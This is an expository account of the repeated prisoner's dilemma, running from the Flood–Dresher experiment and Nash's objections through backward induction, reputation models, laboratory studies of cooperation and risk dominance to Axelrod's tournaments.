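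At first, Alchian expected both players to defect. Williams tried cooperating, and after about ten rounds Alchian started cooperating too. But Alchian resented earning half as much as Williams and kept defecting from time to time, and Williams would respond by defecting in the next round. Both players kept a log of comments. Williams wrote "The stinker" after one of Alchian's defections and "He can't stand success" elsewhere in his log.

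When Alchian alone defected, he earned half a penny more than under mutual cooperation, and Williams earned two pennies less. If Williams then defected while Alchian cooperated, Alchian earned nothing over the two rounds instead of a penny, and Williams earned one penny instead of two. Alchian had defected to get a fairer share, but both players ended up with less than if they had kept cooperating.

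Both players saw that it would make sense to defect in round 100, when the other could no longer retaliate. Alchian worried about how to start defecting before Williams did. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a principle of splitting the difference would better explain play in such games. John Nash disagreed about what they had tested. In the comments where he described grim trigger, he wrote that the experiment amounted to "one large multimove game", and that nobody could treat it as a hundred separate ones.

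Nash conceded that the only exact equilibrium was for both players to defect every time, but he thought grim trigger came very close to being one. Against a partner who follows grim trigger for a hundred rounds, a player does best by cooperating 99 times and defecting in the last round. Departing from grim trigger in this way would have earned Alchian half a penny more than the 50 cents from steady cooperation, and Williams a penny more than a dollar, a gain of 1 per cent for each.

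He also doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred rounds. He expected people to play roughly as if the game had no known end, with perhaps a few early tests of the other player's resolve and a "little flurry of aggressiveness" in the last rounds. This is a fairly good description of how Alchian and Williams played, although Nash wrote it after seeing the results. He was surprised by how much money they had wasted, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

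Barkley Rosser (Econlib, 2013) repeats a story that Nash was so upset by the players' failure to defect that he turned away from game theory. The written comments give this story little support. Nash also took part in another experiment soon afterwards, with Kalisch, Milnor and Nering, who presented it at a conference in 1952. Their paper advised experimenters not to keep the same players together, because people tend to treat a run of games as a single, more complicated game. Nash had already suggested a version of the Flood–Dresher experiment in which opponents would rotate and nobody would learn the others' choices until the end, and he predicted that its results would be very different.

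Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments and kept their own interpretation.

### Reasoning backwards from the end

Suppose two players with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 know that they will play a hundred rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round 99, each knows that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now. Cooperating therefore can't win any cooperation later, and both defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and to each earlier round, back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. The players defect from the start and earn 100 points each, instead of the 300 each would earn if both always cooperated.

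A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. In any plan where the players sometimes cooperate, there is a last round in which either of them does. A player who cooperates in that round could gain at least one point immediately by defecting instead. The other player would have no later cooperation to withdraw in response, because both were already going to defect in every later round, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

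Neither argument applies when the game has a continuation probability instead of a fixed end, because no round is certain to be the last. So grim trigger can be an equilibrium in a game that lasts a hundred rounds on average, but not in one that lasts exactly a hundred.

Backward induction requires the players to know a lot about each other. In round 100, A needs to know only A's own payoffs. To be sure about round 99, A must also know that B is rational and will defect in round 100. To be sure about round 98, A must know that B knows the same about A. Each earlier round adds another requirement of this kind. Game theorists call something common knowledge when both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Nash compared the problem to the hangman's paradox, in which a condemned man reasons backwards, day by day, that a surprise execution can never happen, and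 is then surprised when it does.

The prediction of constant defection also requires the length of the game to be common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this assumption can allow cooperation in equilibrium. For example, two business partners may both know that a contract ends in December. If each is slightly unsure whether the other knows it, or whether the other knows that they know it, constant defection no longer follows.

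People rarely play as backward induction predicts. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time as Flood and Dresher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players followed the prediction, so ignorance of the theory was probably not the main reason. In many more experiments by the early 1980s, both players commonly cooperated for at least part of the game and earned more than they would have in equilibrium.

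### A small doubt about the other player

People may follow this pattern because they are not very rational or not very selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) offered another explanation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They kept the fixed last round and two players who care only about their own payoffs, but assumed that player A thinks there is a small chance that player B can only play tit-for-tat.

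A two-round game shows why this matters. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise defects in both rounds. A will defect in round 2 in any case, because nothing comes after it, so A only has to choose a move for round 1. The table gives A's total score.

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always defects | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates, then defects** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 7p |
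| **A defects twice** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 4p |

Cooperating first is at least as good as defecting first when 1 + 7p ≥ 2 + 4p, or p ≥ 1/3. If B plays tit-for-tat, A gives up two points by cooperating in round 1 but can then exploit B in round 2, so A can have a reason to cooperate without liking B or caring about fairness.

One third is a high probability to require, and adding rounds doesn't reduce it if a selfish B still defects throughout. In a game of three or more rounds, A could defect first, see what B did, and cooperate from then on if B had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, A would score only one point less than by cooperating from the start, getting 5 and then 0 instead of two 3s. Against a constant defector, A would score one point more. A would therefore cooperate in the first round only if p were at least one half.

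Longer games help because they give a selfish B a reason not to defect from the start. Suppose ten rounds remain and A will keep cooperating as long as B does. If B defects now, B gets 5 but reveals that B is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then leads both players to defect in the remaining nine rounds, and B gets 1 in each, for a total of 14. If B instead copies tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, B gets nine 3s and a 5, for a total of 32. In practice A will stop cooperating before the end. But even if A cooperated for only three more rounds, defected in the fourth while B was still cooperating, and both defected after that, B would get 15, which is still more than 14.

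A selfish player, B, imitates a tit-for-tat player to protect a reputation for reciprocating. While the imitation lasts, the other player, A, learns nothing from B's behaviour, because a genuine tit-for-tat player would make the same moves. A can't gain by defecting early, because even a selfish B will retaliate to avoid revealing that it is selfish.

A risks very little by cooperating. With n rounds left, A can cooperate until B defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Compared with mutual defection throughout, this gains A at least 2n points if B is a genuine reciprocator. If B is selfish, A loses at most one point, in the round when B first defects. With a hundred rounds left and only a 1 per cent chance that B is genuine, the expected gain is at least 2 points and the expected loss is less than 1.

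Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. If we exclude any equilibrium that another equilibrium would improve on, their formula implies that, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, nobody defects while more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain. If p is 10 per cent, that is 63 rounds, so a hundred-round game would begin with at least 37 rounds of cooperation and a thousand-round game with at least 937.

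For a doubt of 1 per cent, the formula's upper limit on defection is 603 rounds, so it guarantees no cooperation in a game of a hundred. But the limit can be much higher than the actual number of rounds with defection. In one example from Kreps and colleagues, the limit is ten rounds, although the players should defect only in the last. They did not fully work out how the final rounds would go, because the strategies there are very complicated.

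Cooperation lasts until near the end even if A knows that B is selfish, as long as B's selfishness is not common knowledge. Suppose B isn't sure that A knows. B will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A, and A will pretend to be deceived, because A also earns more while the pretence continues. Kreps and colleagues extend this to further layers, in which B knows that A knows, but A isn't sure that B knows this.

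Other kinds of doubt are less effective at sustaining cooperation. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates in return. If only one player is unsure whether the other is like this, both defect throughout. If both are unsure, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but constant defection is also an equilibrium. The strong result therefore depends on people believing that the other player might use tit-for-tat or something very like it, and mathematics can't establish whether people believe this.

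The model by Kreps and colleagues fits the end of Alchian and Williams's game, where sixteen rounds of cooperation were followed by defection in the last two. It fits the middle badly. Alchian defected alone 18 times, which a selfish player guarding a reputation would not have done. This suggests that he was bargaining over the unequal payoffs, a motive the model does not include.

### Changing what players believe

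If a small doubt sustains cooperation, a larger doubt should produce more cooperation. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with four groups whose members each made 200 choices. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) describe the design. In the "Partners" group, people played twenty games of ten rounds each, so they could build a reputation within each game. In the "Strangers" group, they played 200 one-shot games, which comes close to the experiment Nash had proposed. The other two groups played like Partners, except that the opponent might be a computer program. Andreoni and Miller varied the chance of meeting the program to change how much players would expect to gain from a reputation.

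People responded much as the model predicts, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that it was a good guide to behaviour. This is stronger support than the pattern of cooperation within a single game can provide, because the experimenters changed how likely people thought they were to face a machine. A late collapse in cooperation has many possible explanations, including boredom and slow learning, but neither of those would make people respond to the odds of facing a machine.

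The Strangers' behavior is harder to explain with the model. They had no reputation to protect, yet a steady share of their choices were cooperative throughout the 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller attributed this to "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring with them to the laboratory. If some people do cooperate without expecting a return, a selfish player can reasonably believe that the partner may be one of them, which supports the model. But some of the cooperation among Partners may also have come from altruism rather than from concern for reputation.

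Russell Cooper, with DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996), compared reputation and altruism as explanations and found neither sufficient. People cooperated in one-shot games, where the reputation model implies that they should not, and the model did not match their play in repeated games either. Altruism could explain the one-shot games but not the repeated ones. Together with Andreoni and Miller's results, this suggests that the original reputation model describes the incentives correctly but oversimplifies the population by assuming that almost everyone is selfish, with a rare exception who plays tit-for-tat.

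### What experience does

People might still reach the backward-induction outcome once they have played enough games. Someone who has seen partners defect in round 10 of several games may decide to defect in round 9 next time. If the partners learn the same lesson, everyone starts defecting in round 8, and so on. Early experiments gave conflicting results. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later with experience.

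Embrey and colleagues re-examined the data from five earlier studies and found that the disagreement was real. They then ran a new experiment, varying the payoffs and the number of rounds. As players gained experience, some who had defected from the beginning learned to start by cooperating, but among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier.

The average round of first defection can rise even when pairs who cooperated from the beginning start to defect sooner. Suppose that half of all pairs initially defect for the first time in round 1 and the other half in round 9, so the average is round 5. Later, every pair cooperates until round 8. The average has risen to round 8, although the pairs who used to cooperate until round 9 now defect one round sooner.

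The payoffs help explain why the process is slow. If B is going to start defecting in a certain round, A gains 2 points by starting one round earlier instead of in the same round. Starting two rounds earlier gains A nothing, and starting three rounds earlier loses 2 points. A therefore has to guess B's plan almost exactly, and a player who defects too early learns to wait longer. Embrey and colleagues found that people settled on cooperating up to some chosen round, provided the partner did too, and that this round moved earlier only gradually.

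This counts against the reputation model as a description of experienced players, who should have worked out the final rounds and settled into a stable pattern. It counts more strongly against backward induction as a prediction about any experiment of ordinary length. Backward induction implies that the payoffs and the number of rounds should not matter, but both strongly affected how much people cooperated at first.

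In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) used computer simulations to model populations in which more successful strategies became more common. Cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. A laboratory session of an hour or two might show only the beginning of this process.

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play online on twenty consecutive weekdays, for up to 400 games of ten rounds each. Over the first several days, the first defection came progressively earlier in the game, as Embrey and colleagues would expect. After about a week, it stopped moving earlier.

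About 40 per cent of the players were what Mao and colleagues called resilient cooperators. They kept cooperating with partners who cooperated, even though they would have earned noticeably more by defecting sooner. Their presence gave the selfish majority a reason to cooperate until late in each game, which is the incentive that Kreps and colleagues described. But 40 per cent is much more than the small doubt in the Kreps model, and that model doesn't explain why so many people would accept a loss day after day. A learning model that Mao and colleagues fitted to the data predicted that a large enough minority of resilient cooperators could keep cooperation from ever collapsing, but this prediction extrapolates from one month of play.

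### Showing the record

In the 1982 model, a selfish B keeps cooperating because A is unsure what B is like. If A could find out, a selfish B would have no reputation left to protect, and the two should defect from the start. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their version, one player moves first in each round and the other responds. Before a new game, they showed some first movers how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. The purpose was to take away the second movers' chance to build a reputation, so this history differs from the reputation that merchants carry from one partner to the next.

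Cooperation rose overall. First movers trusted second movers more if they had cooperative records, which is consistent with the model, since a good record makes it more likely that the partner is a genuine reciprocator. But they did not trust those with bad records any less, which is inconsistent with the model, because evidence of selfishness should lower a player's estimate of p and willingness to cooperate.

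Some of the records may have been hard to interpret, because a selfish second mover who imitates a reciprocator looks just like one until near the end of a game. The most informative entry is therefore the response to cooperation in the final round. But ambiguity should weaken the effect of both good and bad records. Cox and colleagues concluded that they needed a different model of behaviour to explain the one-sided response.

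## Laboratory games with no known last round

When players know that round 10 is the last, cooperation tends to collapse as that round approaches. But neighbours, business partners and rival firms seldom know which of their dealings will be the last. Experimenters can reproduce this uncertainty by keeping players from knowing when a game will end.

### Ending the game at random

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the standard method in 1978. After each round, a random draw determines whether the same two people play another, and the players know the continuation probability, δ, from the start. A game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5, four when it is 0.75 and ten when it is 0.9.

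Roth and Murnighan found that δ had only a modest effect. When they raised it from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent. In their second experiment, in 1983, people cooperated less at 0.895 than at 0.5. But each person played only one game at each value of δ, against a programmed opponent.

Later experimenters gave people more practice. When a game ends, the computer pairs each player with another person in the room, and a new game begins with the same payoffs and δ. Players learn how the game works and how others tend to behave, but each game starts a new relationship. Some experimenters also make sure that nobody can influence a future partner, even through a chain of other players. In their 2016 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this precaution made no difference to players' choices in the first round of each game.

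Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected in 1997 that nobody believes an experiment can go on for ever. If players are certain that the session will be over by midnight, the last round before midnight is a known last round, and backward induction applies again. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that although cooperation drops close to zero in the last round of fixed-length games, they know of no similar drop at the end of sessions with random endings. Players also understand the odds fairly well. When Pedro Dal Bó asked people in 2005 how long they expected games to last, their guesses averaged 1.96 rounds where the right answer was two, and 3.81 where it was four. Still, a player's own sense of the odds may differ a little from the official δ, so comparisons between low and high δ are more reliable than results that depend on its exact value.

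Dal Bó also compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same average length. People cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last, as the theory predicts. A later study of contributions to a shared fund found no such difference on average, although contributions fell further by the end of the fixed-length games.

### Six versions of one game

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, asked whether people learn to cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium. They recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University, who each played between 23 and 77 games for points worth 0.6 cents each. In every game T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, which made six versions, and each student played only one.

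The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), gives a threshold of 0.72 when R is 32, 0.4 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48. Five of the six versions therefore have a cooperative equilibrium. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a game. Choices in later rounds are harder to compare because they depend on the partner's earlier choices.

| R | δ | Cooperative equilibrium? | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation across all games |
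|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | No | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | Yes | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | Yes | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | Yes | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, students cooperated no more when δ was higher, but across all games a higher δ led to more cooperation at every value of R. Roth and Murnighan's players had no chance to learn, which probably explains the weak results in that study.

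Cooperation also changed during the sessions. In the version with no cooperative equilibrium, it fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to less than 6 per cent in games that began between rounds 111 and 120, about as low as in one-shot games. In the other five versions combined, it rose only from 39 to 50 per cent. In eight of their fifteen sessions, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first.

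The grim-trigger condition seems nearly necessary for lasting cooperation, but it is not sufficient. When R was 32 and δ was 0.75, the game barely met the condition, and about three quarters of the students still defected in the first round.

### The pooled experiments

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. About two thirds of the choices came from papers that one or both of them wrote, but the main results also held in the other researchers' data.

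They used these data to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. With the 1978 payoffs, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game. In the seventh game it increases from 30 to 69 per cent, and in the fifteenth from 20 to 81 per cent. Practice therefore makes people less cooperative when the game is likely to end soon and more cooperative when it is likely to continue.

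By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when a cooperative equilibrium existed, compared with 14 per cent when it did not. The 49 per cent is an average across versions of the game, with nearly everyone cooperating in some and hardly anyone in others.

The survey also gives some evidence about motives. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players make their move depend on whether the current round would turn out to be the last. Players were more likely to defect if it was, which means that much of their cooperation must have been aimed at gains in later rounds. In another study, people who gave more money to a stranger were more cooperative than others only when no cooperative equilibrium existed. This suggests that kindness matters most where self-interest gives people no reason to cooperate.

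### How confident a player must be

The grim-trigger condition leaves out strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about which strategy the partner will follow. Suppose T is 37, R is 30, P is 17, S is 0 and δ is 0.8. The grim-trigger threshold is (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35, and δ is well above it. Suppose also that each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. The table gives A's expected total over the whole game.

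| | B follows grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 30 / 0.2 = 150 | 0 + 68 = 68 |
| **A always defects** | 37 + 68 = 105 | 17 / 0.2 = 85 |

The 68 in two of the cells is the value of mutual defection from the second round onwards, 0.8 × 17 / 0.2.

If B follows grim trigger, A gains 45 points by following it too instead of defecting. If B always defects, A loses 17 points by cooperating in the first round and nothing in later rounds. Let p be the chance that B follows grim trigger. Cooperating gives A a higher expected score when 45p is greater than 17(1 − p), so p must be greater than 17/62, or about 27 per cent.

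In general, the belief threshold is

**p\* = L / (L + G), where L = P − S and G = (R − δP) / (1 − δ) − T.**

L is what a cooperator loses against a constant defector, and G is what a cooperator gains against grim trigger. A longer expected future increases G. In the example, A needs to be 74 per cent confident that the other player is using grim trigger if δ is 0.5, but only 13 per cent confident if δ is 0.9.

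The belief threshold also depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone. If S were −30 instead of 0, the belief threshold would rise from 27 to 51 per cent, but the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.35.

Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when the belief threshold is below one half. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow either strategy does better by cooperating in that case. Rearranging the formula gives the condition δ > (T − R + P − S) / (T − S), a threshold of about 0.65 in the example. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the two suspects' game, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6 and the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5. If δ is 0.55, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but a player does better by cooperating only if they think the partner is more than about 69 per cent likely to follow the cooperative strategy.

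### How well the belief threshold predicts cooperation

The next table puts the six versions from the Dal Bó and Fréchette experiment in order of their belief thresholds.

| Version | Belief threshold | First-round cooperation across all games |
|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | Cooperation never pays | 10% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 81% | 26% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 72% | 19% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
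| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 27% | 61% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 16% | 85% |

Students cooperated more as the threshold fell, except in the versions with thresholds of 81 and 72 per cent. In the three versions where cooperation was risk dominant, the rate of first-round cooperation rose from 47 per cent early in the sessions to 71 per cent late. In the two where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 per cent.

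The belief threshold also predicts cooperation better than the margin by which δ exceeds the grim-trigger threshold. That margin is 0.42 when R is 48 and δ is 0.5, and 0.35 when R is 40 and δ is 0.75. But students cooperated more in the second version, as the belief threshold predicts.

High cooperation seems to require a belief threshold well below one half, with no sudden change at one half itself. In the pooled data, two groups played with δ at 0.875 and payoffs that made cooperation risk dominant. The first group's threshold was 5 per cent, and by the seventh game 86 per cent of its members opened by cooperating. The second group's threshold was 35 per cent, and only about a third did. Members of the second group stood to lose much more by cooperating when the other player defected.

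Boczon, Vespa and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, extended the threshold to games with more players. They varied the payoffs and the number of players, and found that the threshold remained a useful predictor of long-run cooperation. Cooperation can be harder in large groups because a player has to rely on more partners. Suppose cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that every partner cooperates is above 27 per cent. A player with one partner needs to be more than 27 per cent sure of that person, while a player with three partners who decide independently needs to be about 65 per cent sure of each.

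Strategic uncertainty may not explain every failure to cooperate. *Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible* describes a modified game in which players did not have to choose between cooperating and avoiding strategic risk. Even then, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. The paper attributes this partly to the complexity of repeated games and partly to some uncertainty that the usual models leave out.

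### Learning from earlier partners

Groups that play the same version can behave quite differently. In the pooled data, players whose last partner cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of their next game, although they usually had a new partner. Players were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of fifteen rounds than after a game of five. If players' beliefs start close to the threshold, a few lucky or unlucky games may be enough to move a whole session toward cooperation or defection.

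*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) models this process using data from 161 sessions with 2,612 participants. In the model, a player's first move depends on how far δ is above or below the risk-dominance threshold and on how many points the player has earned in past games after opening with each move. The way the player responds in later rounds never changes.

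In one example, δ equals the risk-dominance threshold, and a new player has a 43 per cent chance of opening with cooperation. After a game with five rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If the player instead exploits a cooperator in the first round and both then defect for four rounds, the chance falls to 31 per cent. Mutual cooperation would have earned the player more, but the player learns only that defecting earned something.

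Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted the model's six parameters to data from some sessions and used it to predict average cooperation in others. The model reduced the squared error by 73 per cent compared with predicting the same average for every session. The best machine-learning method reduced it by 72 per cent, and a simple formula based on the risk-dominance threshold reduced it by 63 per cent. The model's lead over machine learning grew when they tested the methods on kinds of games absent from the fitting data.

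They also simulated sessions of 10,000 games. When δ was slightly above the risk-dominance threshold, the cooperation rate could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 79 per cent. If the model is right, payoffs and δ are not enough to predict what a particular group will do in such a game, however long it plays.

These studies infer people's beliefs from their actions. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) instead uses data from 394 students who stated their beliefs directly. The students played 25 games with the 2011 payoffs and a δ of 0.75. At the start of each game, they chose one of ten strategies, which the computer then played for them. In the first and last games, they also said how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

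Gill and Rosokha looked for two kinds of reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that others choose strategies at random and picks the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that others are level-1 players and picks the best reply to them. A student's choices don't always show which kind of reasoning they used, since one student may always defect because they expect random play and another because they expect everyone to defect. A substantial share of the students fitted one of these descriptions. Level-2 reasoning was more common in the last game than in the first, and among students who did better on a test of logical reasoning. But thinking harder about a partner helps cooperation only if it leads a player to expect cooperation, and the students who did better on the test were no more likely to cooperate.

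### Which strategies people use

A strategy includes responses to events that may never happen. If two people cooperate in every round, their choices don't show whether they would have punished a defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore start with a list of plausible strategies. They assume that each person sticks to one of them in the later games but makes occasional mistakes, and calculate which mix of strategies makes the observed choices most likely.

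Combining many games makes it easier to identify a player's strategy. Someone who cooperates throughout most games could be following grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally. If, in the few games where a partner defects, that person responds by defecting for the rest of the game, grim trigger is the better explanation. The method's main weakness is that if researchers leave a popular strategy off their list of candidates, its users are assigned to the closest strategy on the list.

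According to the survey, three strategies account for most play: always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. They make up a majority in 15 of the 17 versions of the game with estimates, and at least 70 per cent in 11. The mix depends on the incentives. When R was 32 and δ was 0.5, an estimated 91 per cent of students always defected. When R was 48 and δ was 0.75, almost none did, and 55 per cent played tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation is usually rare, so most people who cooperate are prepared to punish defection.

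Yves Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced players choose partly at random after the first round. In the data from Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after both players had cooperated and 5 per cent after both had defected. When only one player had cooperated, that player cooperated again 31 per cent of the time, and the other player switched to cooperation 33 per cent of the time. If everyone followed tit-for-tat exactly, the last two figures would be 0 and 100 per cent.

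The averages don't prove that anyone randomises, because a mixture of constant defectors, punishers and unconditional cooperators could produce similar figures. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that five fixed strategies exactly match 79 per cent of experienced play in games of more than two rounds. But only about 14 per cent of the choices in the larger data set follow one-sided outcomes, which would best separate the two explanations. The evidence is much better on how people begin a game than on how they respond once cooperation breaks down.

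### When moves go wrong

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes defect by accident, as when a payment gets lost or a colleague who promised to help falls ill. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 participants at Harvard. They set δ at 7/8, and in most sessions a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up playing, not the one their partner had intended.

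At this error rate, at least one of the two moves goes wrong in 23 per cent of rounds. Two grim-trigger players can expect their first error in about the fourth round, and they defect from then on. If A and B both play tit-for-tat and the computer changes A's cooperation to defection in round 2, B copies the defection in round 3 while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep taking turns defecting until another error interrupts them.

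A player can avoid this by ignoring the first defection. Suppose a partner who has cooperated so far has a 5 per cent chance of deliberately defecting in the next round. The player then sees a deliberate defection with probability 0.05 × 7/8, or about 4 per cent, and an accidental one with probability 0.95 × 1/8, or about 12 per cent. A defection that the player sees therefore has about a 73 per cent chance of being accidental.

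Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means not punishing a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after punishing. In one set of sessions, cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 8. Players let a first defection pass 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent when the error rate was 1/16, and 66 per cent when it was 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Forgiveness rose from 19 per cent without errors to 47 per cent at 1/16 and 32 per cent at 1/8. Players seem to have coped well with occasional errors but not with frequent ones, as total cooperation was 78 per cent without errors, 82 per cent at 1/16, and only 59 per cent at 1/8.

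The researchers then calculated the average number of points each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people had used. The error rate was 1/8, and the columns show how much a cooperative move gave the partner. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Lenient grim trigger defects forever after two consecutive rounds in which either player defected.

| | Partner gets 3 | Partner gets 4 | Partner gets 5 | Partner gets 8 |
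|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| **Lenient grim trigger** | 2.4 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| **Grim trigger** | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| **Always defect** | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When cooperation was valuable, strategies that permanently stopped cooperating after one defection did poorly. Tit-for-two-tats earned 24 per cent more than grim trigger in the last column, but only 2 per cent more than tit-for-tat. Leniency was useful over a wider range of payoffs than forgiveness. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points, lenient grim trigger earned more than any other strategy that people used, although it never forgives. When cooperating gave the partner only 3, no cooperative equilibrium existed, and always defecting was best.

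Lenient players can also be exploited. Someone who defects in every other round never triggers punishment from tit-for-two-tats, unless an error intervenes. With 8 points at stake, a player could have earned about 0.2 per cent more than tit-for-two-tats by defecting in the first round and playing tit-for-two-tats from then on, but the researchers found no sign that anyone did. Players could hardly have noticed such a small gain among so many errors.

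Errors also made risk dominance a worse predictor. Cooperation rose most, from 32 to 49 per cent, when the benefit to the partner increased from 3 to 4 points, but tit-for-tat became risk dominant only at 5. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

Always defecting earned the least in the last column, yet an estimated 23 per cent of players there used that strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players never learned that other strategies earned more. About 16 per cent of the group defected in more than 85 per cent of all rounds, so they rarely saw how a partner would respond to steady cooperation. Meeting a partner who opened by cooperating did not make these persistent defectors more likely to cooperate in the next game.

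## Axelrod's tournaments and the trench truces of the First World War

Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how each strategy would score against the mix of strategies that people at Harvard had used. About thirty years earlier, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had similarly compared computer programs. Tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments and became the best-known strategy for the repeated game. Axelrod used the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to explain why enemy soldiers in the First World War often avoided shooting one another.

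### The two tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs, and received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. The payoffs in each round were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, not by matches won. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

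Anatol Rapoport, of the University of Toronto, entered tit-for-tat. It was the shortest program, and it won with an average of 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint the scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Axelrod called the top eight programs "nice", meaning they were not the first to defect. Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended mostly on how they did against the rest. Against an entry called DOWNING, for instance, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and the third-placed program only 158.

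Axelrod sent the results to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, which he also advertised in computer magazines. He received 62 entries from six countries and again added RANDOM. Players no longer knew when a match would end. Under the rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes δ about 0.997, far above the two thirds that tit-for-tat needs to deter a single defection. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

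Axelrod had shown that tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth. Part of the reason was a program called TESTER, which defected in the first round of a game to test whether the other program would retaliate. If it did, TESTER apologised by cooperating and then played tit-for-tat. If not, TESTER soon began defecting in every other round. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes that pattern, so TESTER averaged 4 points a round against it, while tit-for-two-tats averaged 1.5. Tit-for-tat avoided this because it retaliated at once, which led TESTER to apologise.

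Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again. TESTER came forty-sixth, because its probing lost it more points against other programs than it gained from the easygoing ones. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, and only one of the bottom fifteen was.

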